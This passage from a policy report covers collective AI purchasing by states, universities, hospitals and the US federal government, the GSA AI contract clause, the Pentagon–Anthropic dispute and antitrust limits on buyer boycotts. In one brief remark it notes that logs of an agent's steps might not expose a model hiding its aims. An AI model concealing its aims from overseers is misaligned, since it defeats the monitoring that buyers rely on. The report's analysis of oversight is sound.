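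Kim and Kesari also examined 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, which led many of the ValuePoint negotiations. They sorted the contracts' 3,771 provisions by subject:

| Subject | Share of provisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnities | 77% | 2,904 |
| Transparency, including audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity, including notice of breaches | 3.0% | 113 |
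| Fairness and accountability, including bias testing | 2.4% | 91 |

That is less than one transparency provision per contract, and less than one fairness provision for every two contracts. The count doesn't measure how strong the provisions are. A clause that lets a state inspect a system at any time is worth more than five that require a quarterly report, but it counts as only one provision. Long contracts also need a lot of boilerplate, so even a very protective one might have a low percentage of protective provisions.

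The lead state's wording matters more than it would in a contract for one state, because every state that joins gets it too. If Utah negotiates a good audit clause, dozens of governments can use it without negotiating their own, but they may go without an audit if Utah forgets to ask for one. The published figures don't compare cooperative contracts with ones that states negotiated alone, so they cannot show whether cooperation weakens terms on average.

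The lead state has a free-rider problem because it alone bears the burden of a harder negotiation. The vendor knows that any concession may spread to other states, which usually haven't promised to buy anything. It therefore faces most of the cost of conceding to a large coalition without being sure of the coalition's business. The lead state would be in a much stronger position if several states placed firm orders conditional on the clause.

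A bad clause can also last for years. The contracts in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's collection run for seven years on average, and Kim and Kesari note that reopening one midway is costly. They describe a system that Michigan bought in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. Neither the original contract nor the 2022 contract for its replacement meaningfully provided for an independent performance audit. An audit might have exposed the errors sooner. But the missing clause was only part of the problem, because Michigan was using the system on its own claimants and presumably could have checked a sample of the accusations without anyone's permission.

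Kim and Kesari want the states to write common AI clauses through the procurement officials' association, which they think would take about a year. They also want states to demand a fact sheet before signing or renewing any AI contract, and to refuse renewal if nobody has tested the system. A compulsory fact sheet would bring in more answers, but judging by the 39 that Kuehnert and colleagues read, many would be too vague to use. The testing rule is more promising because a state can tell whether a test took place, and the vendor loses the renewal if it did not.

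*Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) proposes putting pass marks into cooperative contracts. Cities would agree on a test using their own data, and a vendor that passed could sell to all of them. For example, a city buying software to transcribe emergency calls might require at most five errors per 100 words on a shared set of recordings. Royall led the team that evaluated new technology for San Antonio and ran nearly 30 pilots there. Some systems developed elsewhere failed on the city's streets.

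A contract term that requires a pass mark on tests is definite and gives good vendors something in return. But somebody has to run the tests, and Royall points out that AI has no established system of independent laboratories like those that certify other products governments buy. The pass mark would also cover only the product, not the developer's wider conduct.

### Universities

American universities have shared a security questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), since 2016. University security staff developed it with the technology association EDUCAUSE and two research-network organisations. A vendor fills it in once and can send it to any university that asks. The fourth version, released in 2025, added questions on AI, including whether a customer can switch off the AI features and how the vendor keeps sensitive data out of the model.

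These are practical questions for a university deciding whether to let staff put student records into a product. As with the FactSheet, the answers do not become contract duties by themselves. A university could make them binding by adding one sentence to the contract, in which the vendor guarantees that its answers are true and promises to report any change within 30 days. If the vendor then removed the switch for its AI features, the university would have a claim. Hundreds of universities could add the same sentence without agreeing on anything else.

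Internet2, a nonprofit that runs a research network for American universities, comes closer to joint negotiation. In its NET+ programme, a group of universities evaluates a cloud service and negotiates a common agreement with the vendor, which other members can then join. When Anthropic launched Claude for Education in April 2025, it said it was working with Internet2 through a NET+ evaluation. This gave universities a chance to ask a leading developer for common safety terms, but there is no public sign that they used it to obtain audit access to Anthropic's laboratory or notice of incidents there.

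University systems such as California State have negotiated with developers for all their campuses at once. Their governing bodies can commit every campus, while a voluntary coalition cannot easily commit its members. But the known gains were mainly lower prices and protection for the universities' own data.

A university without rights over the model has few ways to fix a faulty product. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied software that predicts which students are likely to drop out, so advisers can offer help. Colleges generally buy this software from vendors and can't inspect or alter its model. The researchers simulated this situation using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. They tested six ways to make the predictions fairer without changing the model, mostly by adjusting its scores afterwards.

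The adjustments moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing them. Two of the six adjustments favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions of these methods treated small groups as disadvantaged. A college could see better fairness figures on its dashboard while advisers still missed the students who needed help. The experiment covers one college and a much simpler kind of AI than ChatGPT, but it illustrates why a questionnaire answer is a poor substitute for access. A vendor might truthfully disclose a bias that the college cannot effectively correct.

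### Hospitals

Hospitals have several shared questionnaires for AI vendors. The Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems and other organisations that includes Duke and the Mayo Clinic, has produced a disclosure framework for vendors to complete before a hospital buys their product. The Coalition for Health AI has a similar form called a model card, which it likens to a nutrition label. The coalition's members include technology companies such as Microsoft and Google as well as hospitals. That should make the form easier for vendors to accept, but it also means the coalition can't represent only buyers.

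In September 2025 the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It advises hospitals to monitor how well their AI tools work and keep the right to audit vendors' handling of patient data. It also encourages them to report AI safety problems confidentially to independent organisations, so that other hospitals can learn from them. If one hospital reported an error in a note-drafting tool, others using the same tool could then find out about it even if the vendor said nothing.

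All of this is voluntary, and it places more demands on hospitals than on vendors. The Joint Commission could put much more pressure on vendors by making a particular contract term a condition of accreditation. Hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, so vendors would know that hospitals could not easily give up the term. Each hospital would still negotiate alone, but its threat to refuse a contract without the term would be as believable as a coalition's. But if no vendor agreed to the term, hospitals would have to stop using the tools.

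Group purchasing organisations already negotiate AI contracts for hospitals. Premier and Vizient, two of the largest, offer members products such as software that reads scans or drafts clinical notes. The full terms are rarely public, so it is hard to tell whether they cover more than price and the usual protections for patient data. Most of the sellers are firms with finished medical products, many of which depend on another company's model.

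#### Contract language for medical devices

Hospitals and manufacturers have worked together on template clauses before. Networked devices such as infusion pumps can stay in use long after their software becomes insecure. In March 2022 the Healthcare Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the US government on security, published model contract language for device security, written by hospitals, device makers and purchasing groups. It covered issues such as who must fix newly discovered weaknesses, and gave hospitals a common starting point.

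Nine months later, Congress passed a law requiring any company that wants to market a new networked medical device in the United States to show regulators how it will find and fix security weaknesses, and to list the device's software components. The requirements took effect in March 2023. Some of them overlap with the model clauses, but the clauses probably did little to bring about the law. The Food and Drug Administration had suggested in 2018 that it might seek such powers, and members of Congress introduced a bill in the spring of 2022, at about the time the clauses appeared.

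There is also no good evidence on how many manufacturers changed their conduct because of the clauses. Any improvement after March 2023 would be hard to attribute to the clauses, since the law by then required much of the same work. But the law did make the hospitals' task easier, because a manufacturer that must prepare a list of components for regulators has less reason to refuse a hospital a copy. State incident-reporting laws could help AI buyers in the same way.

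### What the leading developers have conceded

No shared questionnaire or template contract is known to have led OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to make a safety commitment that the company was not already offering. A city may have attached the GovAI addendum to a contract with one of them without attracting attention. But if a developer had agreed to let a group of cities audit its laboratory, the coalition would have had good reason to publicise it.

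The known successes involve much smaller companies. Every vendor that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had 200 employees or fewer. Kim and Kesari name Deloitte, Accenture and Pondera as frequent sellers to states, but these companies supply government systems and do not train the leading models. When Royall's team put responsible-AI requirements into San Antonio's larger purchases, it found that the city had too little influence over the market to make them work.

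Sharma and Adler hoped that governments' combined spending would solve this. They pointed out that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases in 2019, more than twice the federal total. But almost none of that went to AI developers. A forecast they cite puts worldwide revenue from AI for "smart cities" at $6.5 billion in 2032, about as much as Anthropic earned in five weeks in the summer of 2026. Royall cites a much larger forecast of over $50 billion by 2030 for AI in government and public services, but that money will be spread over many vendors and countries. Sharma and Adler themselves doubted that the coalition could match the power of the largest companies.

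The 900 agencies have also not agreed to withhold any of their spending, so OpenAI could ignore the FactSheet and still sell to every one of them.

Developers are more likely to meet shared demands when one document can satisfy them all, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with their independent security reports. Public agencies told Kuehnert and colleagues that they use such reports as a rough sign of a well-run company. The GovAI Coalition, HECVAT's editors and the hospital groups could each add a question asking whether the developer will send customers the conclusions of the safety auditor it agreed to hire under the White House accord. Buyers could write a developer's agreement into their contracts, or at least learn of its refusal before signing.

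## The US federal government as a single large AI buyer

The strongest test so far of pooled AI buying is a standard clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) has required since 19 October 2026 in its new contracts for products built on large language models. GSA negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, and agencies often buy through them. In the GovAI Coalition, by contrast, each of the 900 member agencies decides which AI clauses to use.

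The clause gives agencies rights that developers' standard terms leave out, such as the right to test a product for safety with their own benchmarks. But it mainly protects government data. In the same year, the Pentagon used its buying power for the opposite purpose, trying to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models.

### White House policy and the first draft

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts. A company agrees on terms with GSA once, and any agency can then order on those terms. GSA planned to add the AI clause to the catalogue on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

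The clause grew out of White House policy. In April 2025 the president's budget office issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to assess the impact of riskier systems. M-25-22 covers how they buy it and favours American products. An executive order that July required agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning that they are truthful and politically neutral. These policies bind agencies but not their suppliers, so GSA had to turn the policies into contract terms.

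The General Services Administration (GSA) released its first draft of an AI contract clause in March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort yet to define what contractors owe the government when they supply AI. The law firm also noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

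The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. If a vendor's filter blocked requests to profile people from their social media posts, an agency with legal authority to do this could have insisted that the vendor switch off the filter. If the refusals came from the model's training instead, the vendor apparently would not have had to change the model.

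The draft also banned foreign AI, including foreign components. The government would own whatever its staff typed into the system, whatever came out and any version of the model customised for government use. Vendors would have to report a suspected security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. They would also be responsible for other companies whose AI they supplied, even if those companies had no contract with the government.

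Under the draft, if an agency ended a contract because a system violated the unbiased AI principles, which concerned political neutrality and truthfulness, the vendor had to pay the reasonable costs of removing it. This was the only payment the draft specified for a breach. It specified none for a vendor that hid a weakened safeguard, though an agency might still have been able to end the contract.

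### What industry removed or softened

GSA had planned to add the clause to its catalogue within weeks. Instead it gave companies until 3 April to comment, as Wiley Rein reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It published a rewritten draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). Officials asked companies, academics and others for specific improvements at a public session in July, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

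The table follows the terms that changed most.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for any lawful government purpose | Yes | Dropped | Not restored |
| Political neutrality | Vendors follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept, with one example removed | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending the product | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
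| Vendor's liability for removal costs | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies covered | Any provider of the AI | Companies with certain roles, including developers | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The June draft's largest concession was removing the broad licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several others. Vendors no longer had to include trade secrets in the documents they gave the government, and an agency had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Risk-based screening replaced the outright ban on foreign AI. The neutrality principles hardly changed, though Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the new draft no longer names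 diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

Companies still objected to the scope of the duties, which the June draft imposed on the whole supply chain, including companies that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). GSA received more than 75 comments, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes two complaints from opposite ends of that chain.

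Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, did not want to be responsible for models it could not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and argued that the agency had no authority to make a rule for the whole government. Nvidia was worried about companies that publish open models. These companies may have no relationship with the government and may never see its data. Nvidia argued that they could not meet the duties, so the clause would keep their models out of government.

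A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, added that contractors generally could not force a developer to reveal the intermediate steps of a model's work. PSC, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties (PSC, 2026). Some companies warned that they might sell to the government through contracts outside GSA.

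The final text addressed many of these objections. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the policy applies only when the government itself is buying AI, so a contractor can generally use a chatbot internally without triggering it. GSA dropped most of the language about unbiased AI principles and fixed the cap on removal costs at 25%, so a vendor would owe at most $2.5 million on a $10 million order. However, the government can now suspend a product without waiting for a performance problem.

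Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this principle. The principle makes sense for protecting data, because a company that never receives an agency's files cannot leak them. But it works badly for safety, because the company that trained the model knows most about its dangerous abilities and how it behaved in testing. If a contractor runs that model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so may owe the government nothing under the clause.

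### What agencies can now do

Agencies can run automated tests on a product for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. They test the version their own staff use. This is better than testing a demonstration version, because the delivered product may have different instructions or filters. However, Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the vendor need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools for these tests, whereas GSA's March draft required it to provide them.

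Vendors must also report certain changes within seven days of identifying them, including material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails or make its answers more biased or less truthful. The notice must explain why the vendor made the change, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. An agency might therefore learn that an update made a chatbot more willing to help with hacking, but only after the update had gone live.

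Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, within 72 hours. Using an agency's confidential documents to train a commercial model could be such a violation.

When a vendor replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the new one alongside the old. The trial lasts at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the vendor must pass on the news to the agency within five business days and use best efforts to provide access to the replacement. An agency that buys through a reseller may therefore get a shorter trial or none.

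For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the vendor must summarize the recorded steps, including which model handled a request and where the system looked for information. An agency investigating a mistaken payment could use the summary to find the document that caused the error. The clause states that the record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it would not necessarily reveal a model that was hiding its aims.

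All these duties override conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreement, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. Federal agencies therefore get automatically what universities would have to negotiate through the illustrative schedule.

### How enforceable the clause is

The clause does well on the four tests of an enforceable commitment when the promise concerns the product an agency buys. Breaches are detectable mainly because the agency has the right to test the product. Suppose an agency gives a chatbot 1,000 requests it should refuse, such as how to break into a water company's network. The chatbot refuses 990 of them in October but only 900 in November. The agency then has evidence that a safeguard has weakened, even if the vendor has reported nothing.

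The agency might struggle to prove a breach of the seven-day deadline, because it would need to show when the vendor identified the change. "Best efforts" and "material" leave more room for argument. But the agency can suspend the chatbot without winning that argument, which makes suspension the most useful right in the clause. Suspension would immediately cost Anthropic or OpenAI money, because agencies now pay both by usage under the OneGov deals.

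The contracting officer can also end the contract for cause and make the vendor pay some of the cost of removing the system. Federal officials record such terminations where other agencies can see them before awarding new contracts, so a vendor could lose much more than one order.

The clause gives the government much less control over how a developer behaves outside its government work. An agency can test Claude as its staff use it, but the clause does not let the agency inspect Anthropic's laboratory or have a say in what Anthropic releases to other customers. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face or the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not trigger the 72-hour notice, because neither involved data that an agency had put into an OpenAI product.

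Of the three kinds of safety clause, agencies have won good access for testing the product and a narrow form of incident disclosure, but few limits on deployment beyond the right to stop using it themselves. These are mostly the cheap demands that the pooling example suggested a developer would accept. GSA did not need to threaten anything as costly as delaying a model's release.

### Gaps in government-wide buying

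Even a central purchasing office cannot make every agency buy on the same terms. Agencies can buy AI outside GSA's contracts, and the companies that threatened to move their sales elsewhere were relying on this. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to. An agency with an old contract could therefore use the same model as another agency without having that agency's right to test it.

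The clause is also easier to withdraw than a law. GSA issued it through a memo, RGO-2026-01, as a "class deviation", which changes the agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. An administration that wants fewer duties could have GSA rescind it without a vote in Congress. The stated purpose of an earlier version of the memo was to cut nonessential purchasing rules (GSA, 2026). GSA will also take public comments again before making the clause permanent, which gives vendors that failed to remove a duty in October another chance.

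The clause has been in force for only seven weeks, so it is too early to know how well it works. Its success will depend largely on whether agencies have people who can write good tests. The Department of Energy employs scientists who could design a test for dangerous chemistry, but a small agency may have nobody who could. GSA could run shared tests for all agencies, just as one audit could serve 200 universities.

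Other buyers may be able to use some of this work. Zava recommends that private companies copy the trial period and the testing right into their own contracts, but not assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A developer that has already built a way for agencies to run their own tests could let universities use it at little extra cost. The developer could also send universities the notices it writes for the government, with confidential details removed.

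Some public universities might get the clause directly. Federal law lets state and local bodies, including public colleges, buy information technology from GSA's catalogue if the vendor agrees. GSA's March draft defined "Government" broadly enough to include such buyers. A university would need to check that the final clause and its own order give it the same rights as a federal agency, and that it could not get a better price elsewhere.

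### The Pentagon's demand

The broad licence that GSA dropped in June closely resembled a demand the Pentagon had already made of Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. According to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026), Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In this case the seller wanted to restrict how the buyer deployed the model.

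The government argued that the law should set the limits on what the military may do, and that a private supplier should not add its own. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and because a commander cannot easily plan an operation that relies on software whose maker might object. If every supplier of aircraft, satellites and software could veto how the military used its products, the government could lose control over its own defence policy.

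Anthropic answered that the law was not enough for these two uses. Dario Amodei argued in February that existing models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and internet use and have AI combine millions of them into detailed profiles, which most people would call mass surveillance.

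Both sides had a reasonable position on the contract terms. A company can refuse to sell its product for a particular use, just as OpenAI tells hospitals not to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images. A customer can decide that such a limit makes the product useless and buy another one. If the Pentagon had only switched to another product, this would have been an ordinary failed negotiation.

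On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The government normally uses that label for suppliers that might sabotage its systems or let an enemy into them. The designation also put pressure on defence contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in March.

### Two rulings on two designations

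On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in Northern California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful and that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The government had defended the designation on national security grounds. Lin answered that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company would poison its software. But she also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the ruling did not give Anthropic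 a right to sell to the military or to have its two restrictions accepted.

The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different statute, which Anthropic had challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court upheld that designation on 25 September.

The two results can both stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws, and an official can lack a power under one statute but have it under another. The Washington court was not reviewing Lin's decision. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit, a different appeals court in San Francisco, and Weinger reported in August that the government would probably appeal. The findings are still in some tension, since both designations arose from the same dispute and Lin concluded that the government was punishing a critic.

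At the start of December 2026, courts had struck down one designation of Anthropic and upheld the other. The broad measures that Lin found illegal no longer applied, but the Pentagon could still use the surviving designation to exclude Anthropic from purchases covered by the second statute. Further appeals could change either result. The Supreme Court might eventually have to decide how far a national security claim can protect the government when a company accuses it of retaliation.

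Meanwhile, Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government had improved. The company signed the White House accord four days after losing in Washington, and GSA was selling Claude to agencies at a discount. The president's order to stop using Claude was evidently no longer keeping it out of civilian offices.

### What the dispute means for a buyer coalition

The Pentagon had far more power than any group of universities, yet Anthropic went to court rather than drop the two restrictions. Its executives estimated that the defence contracts at immediate risk were worth at least 25 times the cost of the audit in the pooling example. The threat was also believable, because the government had already carried it out.

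Anthropic evidently thought agreeing would harm it more than refusing, though much of that harm may not have been financial. Staff might have left, and customers might have stopped believing its other safety promises. A coalition should not expect its spending alone to force a developer to do something its leaders strongly oppose. It will have a better chance with a demand that fits what the developer already says it believes, such as letting customers see the conclusions of an auditor the developer has promised to hire.

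#### When a rival accepts

Other developers were willing to supply the Pentagon, so it did not need Anthropic to give in. xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's designation. OpenAI accepted the same general wording but said the contract also protected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

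This made Anthropic's refusal less effective as a safety measure, because it could keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon but could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model. A developer that refuses alone may lose the business without preventing the use it objects to. If all the leading developers had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, rely on weaker models or build its own.

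A university coalition needs a developer that will accept an audit its rivals have refused. The Pentagon quickly found sellers willing to give up restrictions, because doing so required little new work. The universities would be asking a developer to take on a new duty, so their first agreement would probably be harder to get.

#### Powers that only a government has

Much of the Pentagon's leverage came from the official security-risk label and the president's order to other agencies, and had little to do with how much it bought. No university has such powers, so the dispute is poor evidence that a coalition with the Pentagon's budget would have as much influence.

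A coalition can still choose another vendor, a freedom that Lin left untouched. Public universities should use this freedom carefully, because the Constitution restricts them too. A state university that refuses to renew a contract because the developer rejected an audit clause has a reason connected to the purchase. But if its president announces that the university is punishing the developer for criticising the state government, the university invites the same kind of claim that Anthropic won in California.

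#### When buyers want fewer safeguards

Large customers do not always want more safety. GSA's March draft would have stopped vendors from enforcing some of their own limits, and GSA narrowed the licence mainly because of pressure from industry. Someone who cares about safety might therefore have agreed with the buyers on testing and with the sellers on refusals.

Officials could also use the final clause for political ends, because it lets agencies test models for "unsolicited ideological content" as well as for safety. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label any view they dislike as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text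 leaves less room for this than the drafts did, but still sees some risk that an official could use it to coerce a vendor.

The right to suspend a product "at any time" carries the same risk. An agency could use it to stop a chatbot that had begun helping hackers, or to punish a vendor whose chatbot gave an accurate but embarrassing answer about the president. The clause would allow both suspensions, although a court might find that the second was retaliation.

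A coalition could reduce this danger by writing the purpose of each right into its contract. The contract could let members test for listed hazards and suspend a product that fails, but not demand weaker safeguards. An independent inspector could decide whether the product had failed. This would make suspension slower than under GSA's clause, so the contract should still let a hospital switch off a tool immediately when patients are at risk.

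Members could also ask the developer to disclose concessions it makes to other customers. If a government persuaded the developer to loosen the safeguards on a model that universities also use, the developer would have to tell the universities within seven days. A secret government contract might prevent it from doing so. The universities could then ask for a simpler promise not to weaken the version they use, whatever the developer agrees to supply to the military.

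## Antitrust limits on buyers acting together

The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic without consulting any other customer. Universities that want to boycott a developer together must first agree to do so, and antitrust (competition) law regulates such agreements. Members of a US coalition can share questions and contract wording with little legal risk, but they could owe large damages if they jointly refuse to buy.

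The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies to universities and hospitals when they buy and sell, even if they are charities. The Justice Department, state attorneys general and injured companies can sue under it. A company that wins gets three times its loss and can collect the whole sum from any one member of the agreement. Suppose the 200 fictional universities in the pooling example boycotted the developer for four months, costing it $20 million in profit. If a court found the boycott illegal, they could owe $60 million.

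### When buyers fix prices

Buyers that stop competing with one another can damage a market just as sellers can. Suppose farmers will grow 100 tonnes of a crop at $50 a tonne but only 70 at $40. If all the buyers agree to pay no more than $40, farmers grow 30 tonnes less. Shoppers may gain nothing from the lower price paid to farmers, because less of the crop is available.

In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), beet growers in northern California accused the region's three sugar refiners of agreeing to pay a uniform price for beets. The growers had no other practical buyer. The Supreme Court held that such an agreement would be illegal even though it was among buyers and harmed sellers.

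Universities would come close to this if they negotiated separately with OpenAI while secretly agreeing that none would pay more than $19 per user. Openly negotiating one contract together is different, because the developer knows it is dealing with a group and can refuse.

### Outright condemnation and the rule of reason

Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing among competitors, "per se", which means without asking whether the members had market power or good intentions. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The members can then point to a benefit, such as lower costs or a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If that isn't so, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. When the harm is obvious,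 a court may skip most of the market analysis and go straight to the members' justification.

Courts usually judge purchasing groups under the rule of reason, largely because of *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest bought stock through a cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The expelled shop argued that this was a group boycott and therefore illegal per se. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule, because joint buying can save money on purchasing and storage and so help small shops compete. The Court would have been stricter if the cooperative had held market power or controlled something a shop needed to compete.

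An AI coalition could make a similar case for a shared audit, which costs $6 million once instead of $6 million for every university. Keeping the findings from outsiders would be riskier. If hospitals could no longer get insurance without an auditor's report on their AI, a group that denied the report to a rival hospital might be withholding something essential.

### Refusing to buy except on stated terms

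The hardest cases concern groups that withhold their business to win a demand, and courts have rarely excused them for having good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price. They argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

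The Supreme Court applied this to quality of care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers wanted patients' X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and the dentists agreed among themselves not to send them. The dentists argued that insurers would misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment patients needed. The Court condemned the agreement under the rule of reason without a detailed market study, because the dentists had denied customers information they wanted.

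A coalition asking for audit results resembles the insurers more than the dentists. But its members would weaken their defence by arguing that universities left to choose freely would buy dangerous AI. A better argument is that buyers cannot compare products whose risks they cannot see, so publishing findings makes developers compete on safety. A developer could still reply that the universities had a less restrictive way to get the audit. In the pooling example, they could have paid for it themselves at $30,000 each, without threatening anyone.

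A boycott carries much more legal risk when its participants demand a better price. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. Many people thought the old fees were too low to attract good lawyers, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. A purchasing group may negotiate the price of a joint contract and turn down a bad offer. But universities that buy separately should not agree with one another to stop buying until they get both an audit and a discount, because demanding the discount could turn a safety boycott of debatable legality into price fixing.

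Groups can also face antitrust liability for how they write standards. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private fire-safety association's electrical code, which many states and cities routinely adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, recruited 230 new members to vote at the association's meeting against a proposal to approve plastic conduit, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that they were only trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code, which the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because they had swung a private body's vote and had a financial interest in the result.

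Vendors should therefore not control the committee that decides what an AI audit must cover. The GovAI Coalition already denies companies a vote. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include technology companies, would need stronger safeguards if hospitals began refusing products that did not meet its standards.

The Constitution protects some boycotts as political speech. In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began boycotting white-owned businesses to demand desegregation and the hiring of Black police officers. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the merchants could not recover losses caused by the nonviolent boycott. Students who cancel their own ChatGPT subscriptions to protest about safety could probably rely on this decision. Universities would find that harder because they would be seeking better terms for themselves on a product.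 The Court declined to apply *Claiborne* in the Trial Lawyers case because the lawyers stood to gain financially. State universities also have little claim to free-speech rights of their own.

### Universities' non-commercial aims

The most favourable precedent for universities is *United States v. Brown University*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1993. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to offer roughly the same amount to any student whom several of them admitted. The Justice Department considered this price fixing. MIT, the only one to go to trial, argued that the agreement let the universities spend their aid on poorer students instead of bidding for the most talented.

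The appeals court held that financial aid was commerce and so subject to antitrust law. But it told the trial court to conduct a full rule-of-reason analysis that took account of wider access to education. The Justice Department and MIT then settled, and in 1994 Congress exempted some cooperation on financial aid.

An AI coalition could cite the case to argue that courts should consider universities' social aims before condemning their conduct, but the decision is less useful than it was. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court held that serving non-commercial goals did not entitle universities' restrictions on college athletes to looser antitrust scrutiny, and left that kind of exemption to Congress. Congress let the financial-aid exemption expire in 2022. By 2024, twelve universities had agreed to pay about $320 million to settle a class action that accused them of breaking the exemption's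 conditions.

### The advertisers who stopped buying from X

Advertisers have recently tried to set common standards for what they buy. Through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, brands and advertising agencies developed "brand safety" standards identifying content their advertisements should not appear beside. Elon Musk's social media company, X, sued the federation and several large advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott.

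Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She ruled that even if X's allegations were true, it had not suffered an injury that antitrust law recognises. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), which defended one of the advertisers, quotes her conclusion that X complained only of customers choosing its competitors. No rival platform had organised the refusal to buy from X, and the advertisers had not stopped X from selling to anyone else. MediaPost's *Musk Taps Former U.S. Solicitor General To Represent X* (2026) quotes Boyle's finding that the advertisers "merely decided that they would not buy from X for their own advertising needs".

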